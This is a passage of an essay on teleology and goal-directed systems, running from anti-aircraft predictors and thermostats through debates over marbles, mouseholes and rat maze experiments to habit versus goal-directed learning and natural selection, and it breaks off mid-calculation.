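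A torpedo that always points at a moving ship takes a longer route than it needs to. Suppose the ship is 1,000 metres to the north and moving east at 10 metres per second, while the torpedo travels at 20. If the torpedo keeps pointing at the ship, it follows a curve and reaches it after about 67 seconds. If it heads 30 degrees east of north from the start, it meets the ship after about 58 seconds, 577 metres east of where the ship began. On this second course, the torpedo seems to be steering by a future event, because there is no ship at the meeting point when the torpedo sets off.

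What steers it is a number calculated from earlier measurements. Wiener and Bigelow worked on this problem during the Second World War, when they tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes so long to arrive that the gunner has to aim well ahead of the plane. The simplest method is to assume that the plane will fly straight on at a steady speed. If f(t) is its position at time t, measured in seconds, and the shell takes T seconds to arrive, the prediction is

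f(t) + T[f(t) − f(t − 1)].

Suppose the plane was at 4,900 metres along its course a second ago and is at 5,000 metres now, so it is flying at 100 metres per second. For a shell that takes 10 seconds to arrive, the device predicts a position of 5,000 + 10 × 100 = 6,000 metres. If the pilot slows down after the gun fires and reaches only 5,700 metres, the shell bursts 300 metres ahead of the plane. The plane's presence at 6,000 metres cannot have aimed the gun, because the plane was not there when the shell burst. The gun was aimed by the prediction, which the device made before the gun fired.

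More generally, if two planes have followed exactly the same path up to now and one is about to turn, the device receives the same measurements from both, so it has to aim the gun in the same way. Wiener builds this restriction into his mathematics by allowing a predictor to combine past and present values of a signal but no later ones. In his example, the past movements of a streetcar approaching a switch do not determine which way it will go.

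Wiener also found that devices that were good at predicting smooth paths were easily upset by small irregularities. In the example above, an error of 5 metres in the latest reading changes the prediction by 55 metres. He therefore used statistics about the signals to find the method with the smallest average squared error. Even so, Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was "not a success".

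Prediction and feedback can work together. Wiener points out that when we shoot at a duck, we try to reduce the difference between where the gun is pointing and where we expect the duck to be. A predictive torpedo can do something similar by recalculating the meeting point as new sounds arrive. If the ship stops, the old prediction becomes wrong, and the torpedo turns once its measurements show the change. Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that a cat chasing a mouse has to anticipate only the mouse's path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to anticipate the paths of both the target and the stone. Engineers specified the calculations in predictive torpedoes, whereas some neural networks learn to plan.

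### What remains of the final cause

Von Glasersfeld argues that Aristotle's final cause combined two ideas. He rejects the first, an ultimate good that draws the world towards it from the future. The second is a result that a person already has in mind, such as the health for which a jogger runs. He thinks this second idea is scientifically respectable and that something like it exists in the feedback loop, where the machine compares what it senses with a reference value already inside it.

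Unlike the thermostat, the jogger remembers that running leads to fitness, and she could take up swimming if she hurt her knee. The thermostat has a set point but no record that burning gas warms rooms. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat goes on closing the same contact. The simplest loops therefore share with the jogger a present standard for comparison, but not the knowledge of how to meet it.

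The standard affects behaviour. Air at 20 °C turns the heating on if the dial is at 22 and leaves it off if the dial is at 18. The same signal can therefore have opposite effects, so a complete description of the machine must include the position of the contact as well as the signal.

The engineer William Powers, whose 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* von Glasersfeld discusses, held that feedback systems control what they sense. On this view, the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own strip, and it regulates the room's temperature only while the two stay close. The candle makes the two temperatures differ, and the result supports Powers. Similarly, if one of the torpedo's microphones loses half its sensitivity, the torpedo will still balance the two signals but point in the wrong direction. Someone who knew only that its goal was to hit a ship would not expect this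 error.

Powers's description is less clearly enough for people. The driver wants to be at the supermarket, and if she discovered that she was only watching a film that looked exactly like it, she would set off again. A defender of Powers can say that she is controlling other perceptions too, such as her memory of how she got there. But if a perfect trick reproduced those perceptions too, she would stop searching and still not have what she wanted. To describe that as a failure, we have to say what her desire is about as well as what she senses.

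In *Top-Down Causation by Information Control*, Auletta, Ellis and Jaeger (2007) draw a much stronger conclusion from feedback. They argue that the structure of the loop and its goal cannot be reduced to any lower-level explanation, and that goals are causes in their own right. Part of their reasoning resembles Meyer's point that other material might have made equally good teeth. A gas boiler and an electric heater can both warm a room to 20 °C, and they belong to the same class because they meet that goal.

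A reductionist can accept this, since the equations for gain and delay also apply to many different machines and mention no future event. Auletta and colleagues agree that a goal works only through ordinary physical processes and adds no energy of its own. A thermostat's goal acts through the position of a contact, so it is hard to see what the goal does that the contact does not.

Another objection is that a thermostat isn't an example of goals arising from mechanism alone, because people built it to act in a certain way. This is true, and the sequence in the table began when someone turned the dial at 8:00. That person's desire for a warm room was an efficient cause of the set point.

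## Marbles in bowls, empty mouseholes and the objections to feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that a machine's purpose showed in its behaviour, whatever its history, so it did not matter that people choose a thermostat's set point. Critics have objected both that this view covers too much and that it covers too little. A marble in a bowl seems to behave as if it had a goal, although hardly anyone thinks it has one. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole plainly has a goal, but there is no mouse to provide the signals that feedback requires.

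### The marble that always comes back

If you push a marble up the side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom, whichever way you push it. It reaches the same outcome by different routes and despite disturbances. Ernest Nagel called these two features plasticity and persistence, and he illustrated them with the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90%. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water, and when it sweats, its muscles release more. An account of goal-directed systems based on these features has to exclude cases like the marble, which simply settle into a steady state. Bedau calls this task the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

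Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that the marble is goal-directed to a small degree and a homing missile to a much larger one. Nagel objected that a description that fitted nearly every process would be superfluous. Allowing degrees partly answers this objection, since "heavy" is a useful word even though everything around us has some weight. Bedau's objection, about faults, is harder to answer. A thermostat with a damaged strip may hold a room at 35 °C as steadily as it once held 20 °C. If persistence is all that matters, its goal is now 35 °C and nothing is wrong with it.

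Another suggestion is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau answers that undiscovered forms of life have goals that nobody cares about, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal.

Nagel preferred to add the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any values of the others. The marble does not meet this condition, because in a given bowl its distance from the bottom determines the force pulling it back. If a 5-gram marble is 1 cm from the bottom of a bowl with a radius of 10 cm, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of about 0.005 newtons. At 2 cm the force is about twice as large.

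Bedau tries several versions of the condition on pendulums, which also return to their lowest point after a push. If two independent variables of any kind are enough, the condition excludes a simple pendulum but not one that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature. Nor does it exclude one that hangs from a balloon, where air pressure controls the height and so, very slightly, the strength of gravity. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums also meet this version of the condition, because factors such as air resistance vary independently of gravity.

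Perhaps the independent variables have to be restoring forces, like the work of the kidneys and the muscles. The rubber and balloon pendulums have only one such force, gravity. Bedau therefore puts a magnet under a pendulum with a steel bob, so that two independent forces pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude this magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

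Nagel later concentrated on how a disturbance relates to its correction. In a working regulator the two cannot be wholly independent, because the correction has to match the disturbance. He therefore required the match to come from how the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, in which two metal balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the balls. Bedau replies that a marble stops returning if someone smashes the bowl, so the match there also depends on how the system is put together.

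The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be too simple or direct. In response, Bedau describes a pendulum with a rubber band, a balloon and an electromagnet that runs on power from a distant waterfall. Another mechanism varies the length of the band with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions make the link extremely indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

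Tugby doubts that intuitions about such cases can support firm conclusions. But Nagel shared the intuition that pendulums have no goals, and for anyone who agrees, Bedau's examples are good evidence that adding variables and complications is not enough to give a system goals.

### Whether a sensor makes the difference

Bedau's last pendulum is complex, but unlike a thermostat, which has a part that registers the temperature, it has no part that registers where the bob is. Tugby notes that requiring a detector and a feedback loop would exclude both pendulums and marbles. Bedau claims in a note that accounts based on internal feedback face similar problems, but his examples do not show this. If we added a light beam that detects which side of the centre the bob is on, and a circuit that switches on a magnet on the opposite side, it would no longer sound strange to say that the device is trying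 to keep the bob in the middle.

A separate sensor also makes a new kind of error possible. If someone shines a torch at the light detector, the device may pull the bob away from the middle, an error like the one the candle causes in the thermostat. A marble cannot make this kind of error. If we tilt the bowl, the marble will settle somewhere else, but only because the lowest point has moved.

The 1943 paper instead excludes the marble because a purposeful object must supply the energy for what it does. This requirement isn't enough on its own. A clockwork car in a pen whose walls narrow to a corner supplies its own energy. It slides along the walls into the corner from most starting points and goes back if we pull it away, even though nothing in the car registers the corner.

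So the sensor and the comparison seem to explain a machine's goals, provided we can say which systems have both. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both sides of the debate had accepted the concept "on more or less intuitive grounds". One problem is to say which part of a system is the feedback. The toilet tank's loop of water, float and valve has no obvious starting point, so two people can describe its causes correctly and still disagree about the feedback. Someone who treats the water level as the output will call the float and its arm the feedback, while someone who treats the valve's opening as the output will say that the water provides it.

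We can even describe a simple pendulum as a loop. If x is a small displacement of the bob, L the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

d²x/dt² = −(g/L)x.

A pendulum's displacement determines its acceleration, which changes its speed, which changes its displacement, and the minus sign in its equation of motion means that a push to the right leads to a pull to the left. Being able to draw a loop therefore doesn't show that a system uses feedback. A better test is whether we can interfere with the measurement without changing the measured quantity. If someone holds up the float in a tank, the valve stays shut even though the tank is empty. A pendulum has no separate measurement that we could interfere with in this way.

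This test does not sort every case neatly. About two billion years ago, in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into a uranium deposit and slowed the neutrons enough to start a nuclear chain reaction. The heat boiled the water away, which stopped the reaction until the rock cooled and the water returned. The water acted rather like a sensor, but the deposit had nothing like a dial.

Mislabelling the parts can also cause practical problems. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) blamed four blunders for delaying the revolution that cybernetics had seemed to promise in psychology. One was misidentifying the control model's signals and functions when applying it. The vagueness matters less to a reductionist, though, than to someone who defines purpose as feedback, because an explanation of why the tank fills needs the right causes in the right order, whichever of them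 we call the feedback.

### Taylor's criticisms and Wiener's reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) began with the definitions given by Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had defined behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that an object that stays still would be "behaving" whenever other things moved around it. Their definition of a goal relied on the word "correlation", which they never explained, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense the clockwork car reaches a correlation with its corner, and almost any resting place would count as a goal unless we implicitly rely on human purposes to choose one.

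Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950). In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, they remarked that there seemed to be little in their earlier paper to which Taylor did not object. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

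They also counted very simple things as purposeful. Tugby reports that their examples included a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. They denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended, because a weapon might pursue victims nobody meant it to kill. They proposed finding a system's goal by putting it in different situations and seeing what it does.

The car is a good counterexample to the view that only a mind could produce such behaviour, but the example does not settle what the car is pursuing. If the man is wearing a red coat, the car may be following the man, the coat or anything warm. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that we should hang the coat on a post and watch what the car does. This method is reasonable, but it works only when there is something for the car to chase.

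Taylor was not satisfied, because he thought that purposes involve desires and beliefs, and that people do not need to watch their own behaviour to discover what they are trying to do. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

Taylor also noticed in 1950 that the object of a goal may not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed this difficulty in a 1959 article and a 1963 book. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If there is no mouse, no signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat. Rosenblueth and colleagues required such a signal only at some time, so perhaps the cat smelled a mouse there yesterday. But that mouse may be dead,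 and the cat might wait just as patiently at a hole a carpenter had cut that morning.

A definition based on reaching the goal by various routes has the same problem, because there are no routes to a mouse that doesn't exist. If we drop the requirement of success, we have to say what makes catching a mouse the goal. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. The cat's crouching fits equally well with waiting for a mouse or waiting for a bird.

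The obvious repair is to say that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. Scheffler replied that the cat would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, yet it is not crouching there to get cream. Tugby adds a case in which the prediction about the mouse fails. Just as the mouse comes out, the cat's owner offers it some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one until then.

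We might say that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way, but it is hard to specify what counts as getting in the way. Nobody could list all the possible obstacles, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the catch, the statement becomes trivial. Tugby compares this with philosophers' failed attempts to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck an object. He concludes that it is worth extending his view of powers to goals, so that being directed at a goal is an irreducible power of some complex systems.

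### Storing the goal inside

A reductionist can also answer that the cat is guided by something inside it, not by the mouse. Perry had already suggested in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917) that purpose consists in an action being determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. Tugby credits Frederick Adams with a version for machines, in which an internal representation, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, fixes the goal of a feedback system.

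A car's cruise control shows how this account deals with failure. As *The Things We Do* explains, the driver presses a button at the desired speed, say 65 miles per hour, and that speed becomes the system's goal. If the car then climbs a hill so steep that it can manage only 58 with the throttle fully open, the stored value is still 65, and the difference of 7 keeps the throttle open. An observer who sees a steady 58 might mistakenly take that to be the goal. If the car ran out of fuel before the top, 65 would still have been its goal.

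A stored goal can even be impossible to achieve. A program could search for an even prime number greater than 2 by testing 4, then 6, then 8, and so on. No such number exists, so the program can't receive a signal from one, but it contains the test that each candidate has to pass, and that test explains why it keeps going. Tugby admits that it isn't clear whether powers can account for impossible goals, since a power is normally a power to do something possible.

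The stored goal also helps with the bowl of cream. The cat presumably has one lasting state that would send it towards cream and another that concerns mice, but only the second is keeping it at the hole. If we could remove its interest in mice and change nothing else, it would wander off, whereas removing its taste for cream would make no difference until some cream turned up. The salmon is no longer a problem either. It changes which state controls the cat, but the earlier crouching depended on the earlier state.

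This answer gives up the purely behavioural definition of a goal, because two cars doing 58 miles per hour on the same hill may have different goals if they store different target speeds. Observers can often work out the target speed from behaviour in other conditions, for instance by following the car over the top of the hill, but that behaviour is then only evidence of the goal.

Tugby objects that it is hard to believe a thermostat literally represents anything. He also suspects that representation may itself be a teleological notion, in which case the account has not reduced teleology to anything else. The first worry seems harmless, because explaining the thermostat requires only a contact in a certain position, whatever we call it. The second is serious for the cat, whose inner state has to be about mice in particular and not about small things that scurry. The fact that this state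 keeps the cat at the hole does not show what makes it about mice.

### Whether a goal has to be good for something

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its behavior lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker and a governor benefits the people using the engine, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anyone. To test this idea, he imagines a creature that balances using an organ that works like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is steady. In both cases the marble becomes part of a system with a goal. Bedau denies that this is merely because the system is now larger and more complex, since a solar system is complex and has no goals.

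Bedau calls something good for a thing when it serves the thing's own interests, whatever others may value. A plant has such interests even though it wants nothing, so water is good for it. The whirlpool in a draining bath would stop without water, but it has no interests for the water to serve. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal. In a note he weakens the requirement, allowing cases where an appropriate person only believed or intended the result to be of value.

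The weapon Rosenblueth and Wiener described is a difficult case for Bedau. Suppose it pursues people nobody meant it to kill, and their deaths benefit no one. On his view, it is not directed at killing them and only behaves as if it were. But it turns when they turn, and they will predict its movements correctly by assuming it is after them.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related objection to cybernetics in 1953. He held that a mechanism can carry out a purpose without having one of its own. A homing torpedo carries out the aim of the crew that fired it, much as a mousetrap carries out the aim of the person who set it, but the torpedo itself has no aim. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, draws on critics of cybernetics from the same period to argue that a goal must come from an agent. He thinks cybernetics blurred the difference between an organism's own purposes and those people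 give to machines.

Jonas's distinction fits the torpedo well but the stray weapon less well, because the stray weapon serves nobody's end and, on Jonas's view, has none of its own. Its steering towards its victims still needs an explanation.

Reductionists can reply that value explains why we care about a goal but not how a system reaches it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Bedau himself, who says that the causal dynamics of the marble and bowl do not change when they become an organ or an instrument. Similarly, if a family moves out in January and forgets to turn off the heating, the thermostat will keep the empty rooms at 20 °C. We can predict the gas bill from the set point and the rate at which the house loses heat, whether or not anyone is there to benefit.

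Benefits do matter over longer periods. People repair useful machines, and animals with useful organs tend to leave more offspring. But these are also efficient causes. Bedau does not rule out a reduction of value itself, and he suggests that investigators can discover empirically whether a plant is flourishing.

The reply still doesn't explain what makes something a fault. The thermostat with the damaged strip holds the room at 35 °C, and its present mechanism fully explains why. The "20" on the dial is only ink unless somebody uses it to choose a temperature. To say that the thermostat has gone wrong, we need a standard from outside the loop, in this case the householder's wishes. Nobody chose a setting for a bacterium, but it may have a standard of its own, because it has to keep itself going to exist, whereas a thermostat that lets the room freeze is still a thermostat.

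## Rats in mazes and laws that cite what a goal requires

Because a cat may wait at an empty mousehole, reductionists looked for a goal stored inside the animal. The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Wiener) thought that a law of behaviour could instead mention the goal directly, without implying that the future influences the present. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he proposed that an animal does B because it is in a situation where its goal, G, requires B.

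Suppose a hungry rat stands at a fork in a maze where only the left-hand passage leads to food, so that reaching the food requires a left turn. This requirement depends on where the walls and the food are now. It therefore holds before the rat moves, and would still hold if the rat fell asleep. An observer can check it by looking at the maze. Taylor's law thus explains the turn by a condition that already holds, and the law isn't trivial, because a rat could fail to make the required turn.

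Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, calls a similar condition an "instrumental property". An animal has one if, given where it is and how it is built, doing a certain thing soon will bring it to a certain state shortly afterwards. Taylor's and Bennett's conditions differ when both passages lead to the food. Reaching the food then requires neither turn, so Taylor's law makes no prediction. Bennett's rule, that the animal does whatever would bring about its goal, would have the rat turn both ways at once. Both laws need a clause saying that the animal takes one of the routes that work.

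A reductionist could accept such a law as a summary of what nerves and muscles do. Taylor suggested, more radically, that the law might be basic, meaning that no law about stimuli or nerves explains why it holds. End-directedness would then be irreducible. He thought the question was empirical and that the evidence did not yet settle it.

### A short cut to food that was no longer there

Many psychologists of the time held that a rat in a maze learns to make particular movements in response to particular stimuli. Against this view, Taylor's side can cite an experiment that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish reported in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946). They trained 56 rats to run across a round table, through a walled alley, and then left, right and right again to a food box. The only light in the room came from a lamp just behind the box. After each rat had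 completed the route five times, the experimenters blocked the alley, removed the food box and the rest of the old route, and attached 18 new paths to the table.

Three rats chose no path within six minutes. Of the other 53, 19 (36%) took the path that led most directly to where the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 longest paths, about four would have taken it. The rats had never run down that path, so no reward could have strengthened that movement. Only 9% took either of the two paths nearest the blocked one, where a habit of following the old route should have led them.

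The food had gone, so no path would have reached it, and the rats can't have been doing what reaching it required. To cover this case, Taylor's law has to cite what the situation requires as far as the animal can tell. Tolman and colleagues built this into their definition of an expectation. A rat "expects food at location L" if, when it is hungry and finds its usual path blocked, it takes the path that points straight to L. The definition includes the rat's training but does not require any food to be at L.

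Untrained animals also show why the law needs this change. If a hungry rat can get food only by pressing a lever, its goal requires a press from the start. The rat is strong enough to press the lever, but it won't do so regularly until it has learned what the lever does. The amended law therefore depends on what the rat has learned as well as on the layout of its surroundings. The reductionist will say that this learning is a present trace of past experience, like the driver's mental map.

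Psychologists have also had trouble repeating the original result. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes a series of attempts that textbooks rarely mention.

| Experiment | Took the direct path | Took the two paths nearest the old route |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1946 | 36% | 9% |
| Near-exact repeat, 1947 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Repeat with nine extra training runs, 1947 | 0% | 30% |
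| Maze with eight choice points, 1948 | 5% | 52.5% |
| People in a virtual copy without the lamp, 2018 | 5% | 35% |

The extra training matters because Tolman and colleagues had suggested that the rats that missed the short cut needed more practice. The lamp matters because the rats may have just run towards it. Tolman and colleagues replied that the paths on either side of the direct one also led close to the lamp, yet only five rats took either one. But those paths also led close to the food's old position, so a rat with a rough map should sometimes have chosen them too.

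*Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018) reports that 20% of people in a virtual maze took the direct path when the lamp stayed at the goal, more than took any other path. This suggests that the lamp guided them. Kim concludes that animals in this kind of maze mostly learn responses, but notes newer evidence that bats fly home by novel straight routes. Taylor's defenders therefore need better evidence than the 1946 maze. Even the original result would not have shown that the law was basic, because a map in the rat's brain would also have explained that result.

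### Noble's reply to Taylor

The physiologist Denis Noble answered Taylor in 1967. He argued that whenever an animal's goal requires B, the situation also meets some condition E that can be described without mentioning a goal, perhaps in terms of the walls, the light reaching the rat's eyes and the state of its nerves. If E always accompanies the condition that Taylor cites, E will serve as the cause of B.

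Noble (2022), in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, recalls thinking that Taylor's account required a difference in behaviour with no corresponding difference in the body. Taylor denied this. He suggested that every behavioural state (B1, B2, B3) might have a neural counterpart (E1, E2, E3), but that only the behavioural series might show a pattern that could count as an explanation. Noble found this interesting and replied that the question was then conceptual and no longer empirical.

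Noble's first argument shows that each case can be described without goals, but not that these descriptions have anything useful in common. Suppose we record the complete state of a rat's brain as it finds food in ten different mazes. We can't predict from a list of these ten brain states what the rat will do in an eleventh maze, but we might be able to if we know it is after the food.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, give an example of how two levels of explanation can coexist. Physical laws may determine every collision of the helium atoms in a drifting balloon, yet we can still predict from the balloon's movement where, on average, the atoms will go. They accept that everything is physical and treat determinism as true, but they do not think all the sciences must reduce to physics. Their example supports Taylor's claim that a complete account of the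 parts may miss a pattern. It doesn't show that the pattern is basic, since we can use facts about the balloon's skin, the gas and the air to work out how it drifts.

Noble's second reply seems too quick, because experimenters can investigate whether the neural states show a pattern. They could work out a rule from recordings in the first ten mazes and see whether it predicts the rat's choice in the eleventh. If the rat uses the same map and method of searching each time, such a rule should exist, and Taylor's law would then have an explanation. Taylor seems to have left room for this outcome, since he said in *Reply to de Sousa and Davis* that he was not offering an argument in principle against reducing purposive action to physical change.

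Noble has changed his mind and now considers organisms purposeful agents. He still thinks that intentions cannot cause behaviour in the way that nerve impulses cause muscles to move. The philosopher Kathy Wilkes agreed, and doubted that explanations by intention and by mechanism often compete, because people usually give them to answer different questions. Many everyday explanations do answer different questions, but Taylor and the stimulus-response psychologists made competing predictions about which path a rat would take.

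### Wright on what translation leaves out

Larry Wright (1968), in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, complained of an "almost paranoid suspicion of teleological concepts" among empiricist philosophers. Many of them assumed that a statement about goals was respectable only if it meant the same as some statement about mechanisms. Wright argued that such translations fail. For example, "The shark was pursuing its prey" means more than that the shark was travelling behind a certain fish at a certain distance.

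Another of Wright's examples is the mating of two Siamese fighting fish, which we could describe purely by their shapes, colours and movements. If those movements had never produced offspring, and some other movements had, the same movements would not have been mating. Describing the fish as mating therefore cannot be logically equivalent to describing their shapes, colours and movements.

Wright's main argument concerns chance. He thought that having a goal depends on getting round obstacles, not on the exact route. A robot, for example, might have three passages to its charging point and use a radioactive source to pick one at random. If the passage is blocked, it backs out and picks again. We can't use any law to predict which passage it will try first. But if one passage is blocked, the chance that it will pick that one five times running is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%, so we can be confident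 that it will soon reach the charger. In Wright's terms, behaviour like this can be teleologically determinate and causally indeterminate.

The argument refutes anyone who includes strict determinism in the meaning of "goal", as Wright thought Ernest Nagel and R. B. Braithwaite had done. The robot's behaviour still has efficient causes. A sensor detects the blocked passage, and a circuit then makes another random choice. These causes leave the route to chance but make the arrival very likely. Wright also granted that every goal-directed system anyone will ever discover may well be deterministic. He defended teleological descriptions in science for how they organise a subject, and a reductionist who does not insist on translating them can agree.

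In *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, Koons credits Taylor and Wright with a more ambitious formula, which Wright later used to analyse functions. It says that B happens for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and happens because it tends to do so. As it stands, this covers too much. Ice may stay in a crack in a rock because it keeps the crack open, but it is not there in order to keep the crack open.

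The philosopher Ruth Millikan also asked how the truth of a statement about what B does now could cause B now, and argued that the formula must refer to what B did in the past. Koons answers that B's tendency to produce G is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help to explain present events. The untrained rat makes this answer less convincing. Pressing the lever brings food both before and after training, but the rat starts to press only once it has learned this. Koons could reply that training changes the rat's internal organisation, on which his definition also depends, but then it is this change that explains why the rat began to press.

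### What a basic teleological law would look like

In "What Would Teleological Causation Be?", John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan tried to state such a law. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, explains their example, a rock whose natural place is the centre of the earth. At every moment, the rock takes the available path that moves it towards the centre fastest for some time afterwards. If a bucket is in the way, the rock falls into it and stays there, because going round the bucket would mean moving sideways first, even though it would get the rock closer in the end.

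This law involves no backward causation, which Hawthorne and Nolan reject for the reason Tugby's unused knife illustrates. But a force pulling the rock towards the centre at each point could produce the same fall, so the law would count as basic only if no such force or other local mechanism explained it.

Kodaj objects that the law does not capture goals in general. He imagines a Moon Stone that jumps most of the way to the moon every five seconds and obeys the rock's law between jumps. Between jumps it would count as seeking the centre of the earth, although it is plainly heading for the moon. A general who delays a campaign to win more decisively also has a goal but does not take the fastest route to it. Kodaj prefers to define irreducible teleology as a disposition to reach an outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, where nothing about the system's parts or surroundings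 explains the disposition.

In a blog post, *Mind and Cosmos*, the physicist Sean Carroll reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel) thinks teleology requires some later states to be significantly more probable than physics alone would make them. We could look for evidence of this in rats by letting a coin toss decide whether food goes to the left or the right of a fork in a maze. The rats would have no experience of that maze and no way to see, hear or smell the food. If only local mechanisms were at work, about 500 out of 1,000 rats would turn toward the food. If 600 did, that would be more than six standard deviations above chance.

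Most researchers would first suspect that a smell was reaching the rats. They could seal the food in glass, replace the air in the maze and use handlers who did not know where the food was. If the rats still did just as well after every known channel was closed, a law citing what the goal requires would become a serious candidate explanation. Getting around obstacles is much weaker evidence for such a law, because mechanisms with sensors and maps can do that too.

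### When the food becomes unpleasant

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed an experiment that separates two explanations of a rat's behaviour, both of which use only efficient causes. Rats first learned to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the researchers fed them the pellets and made them ill with injections of lithium chloride, until the rats refused the pellets. Finally, the rats returned to the lever for a test in which no pellets came out, so they could not learn by pressing that the lever now led to something unpleasant.

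In Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments, rats that had learned to dislike the food they pressed a lever for pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike a different food. Adams reported in 1982 that this effect depended on the amount of training. After the pellets were paired with illness, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats that had made 500 went on pressing much as if the pellets were still worth having.

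Before the illness, Taylor's law would have described both groups as pressing because getting the pellets required it. Afterwards neither group wanted the pellets, but one kept pressing. Taylor could reasonably reply that this group was acting from habit and that his law applies only to behaviour with a goal. But then we need to know what training has done to the rats to know which of them the law covers.

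Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a computational explanation in 2005. On their account, the brain has two ways of deciding what to do. One uses a model of what leads to what, and works out the value of pressing from the present value of the outcomes:

value of pressing = Σ (probability of each outcome × its present value).

The other stores a single number, Q, for the press and adjusts it after each result:

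new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q),

where r is the reward received and α sets the speed of learning. Q records how well pressing has turned out, but not that it produces pellets.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 before the illness and −1 after it, and every rewarded press produces one pellet. As soon as the rat learns to dislike the pellets, the planning method values a press at −1. The stored value is still close to 1, because the rat has not pressed the lever since. If α is 0.1 and presses in the test produce no pellets, Q will still be about 0.35 after ten presses.

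This does not yet explain why training matters, since Q is already close to 1 after 100 presses. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain. Planning works well with little experience, so the brain tends to use it early in training. But working through an action's consequences introduces errors that practice does not remove, while stored values become more reliable with practice, so the brain can eventually switch to them. The theory also explains why rats that learn two actions for two different foods can stay sensitive to a change in one food's value even after long training.

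In the 2019 paper "Habits without values", Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig revised one half of this account. They proposed that habits store no estimate of reward, and that repeating an action in a situation strengthens the habit whether or not the action is rewarded. The effect of training is also less dependable than the early experiments suggested. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people insensitive to a reward's loss of value through longer training. So it would be a mistake to treat 500 presses, or any other number, as the point at which a habit replaces a goal.

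Even planning depends on what the animal has learned about the outcome. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained while hungry did not press the lever less when they were full, unless they had already eaten the pellets while full. A rat without that experience still represents the pellets as valuable. Taylor's law could cover this case only by citing the value the rat assigns to the pellets, which is again a fact about its present state.

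*Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a similar shift in a maze shaped like a plus sign. A rat starts in the south arm and learns to find food in the west arm by turning left. If it later starts from the north, it must turn right to reach the same place, and repeating the old left turn takes it east. Mark Packard and James McGaugh reported in 1996 that most rats went to the old place when tested after about a week of training, but repeated the old turn after about two weeks. When the researchers numbed a brain region called the caudate nucleus before the second test, the rats went to the old place instead. These rats had the same maze and training as the ones that repeated the turn, so an explanation of the difference has to include the state of their brains.

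## Taste buds, trained agents and purposes explained by past selection

Rats that had pressed a lever 500 times kept pressing it for pellets they no longer wanted. The habit had made sense when they still wanted the pellets. Natural selection and neural network training can also produce tendencies that suited past conditions but not present ones.

### How past chewing explains present teeth

A child's teeth start to grow before she has chewed anything, so her own chewing cannot have shaped them, but her ancestors' chewing could. Suppose that 1% of an ancestral population carries a gene for broad back teeth. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that offspring inherit it from a single parent, and that carriers leave 5% more offspring because they get more out of tough food. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.05 in each generation:

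ratio after n generations = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ.

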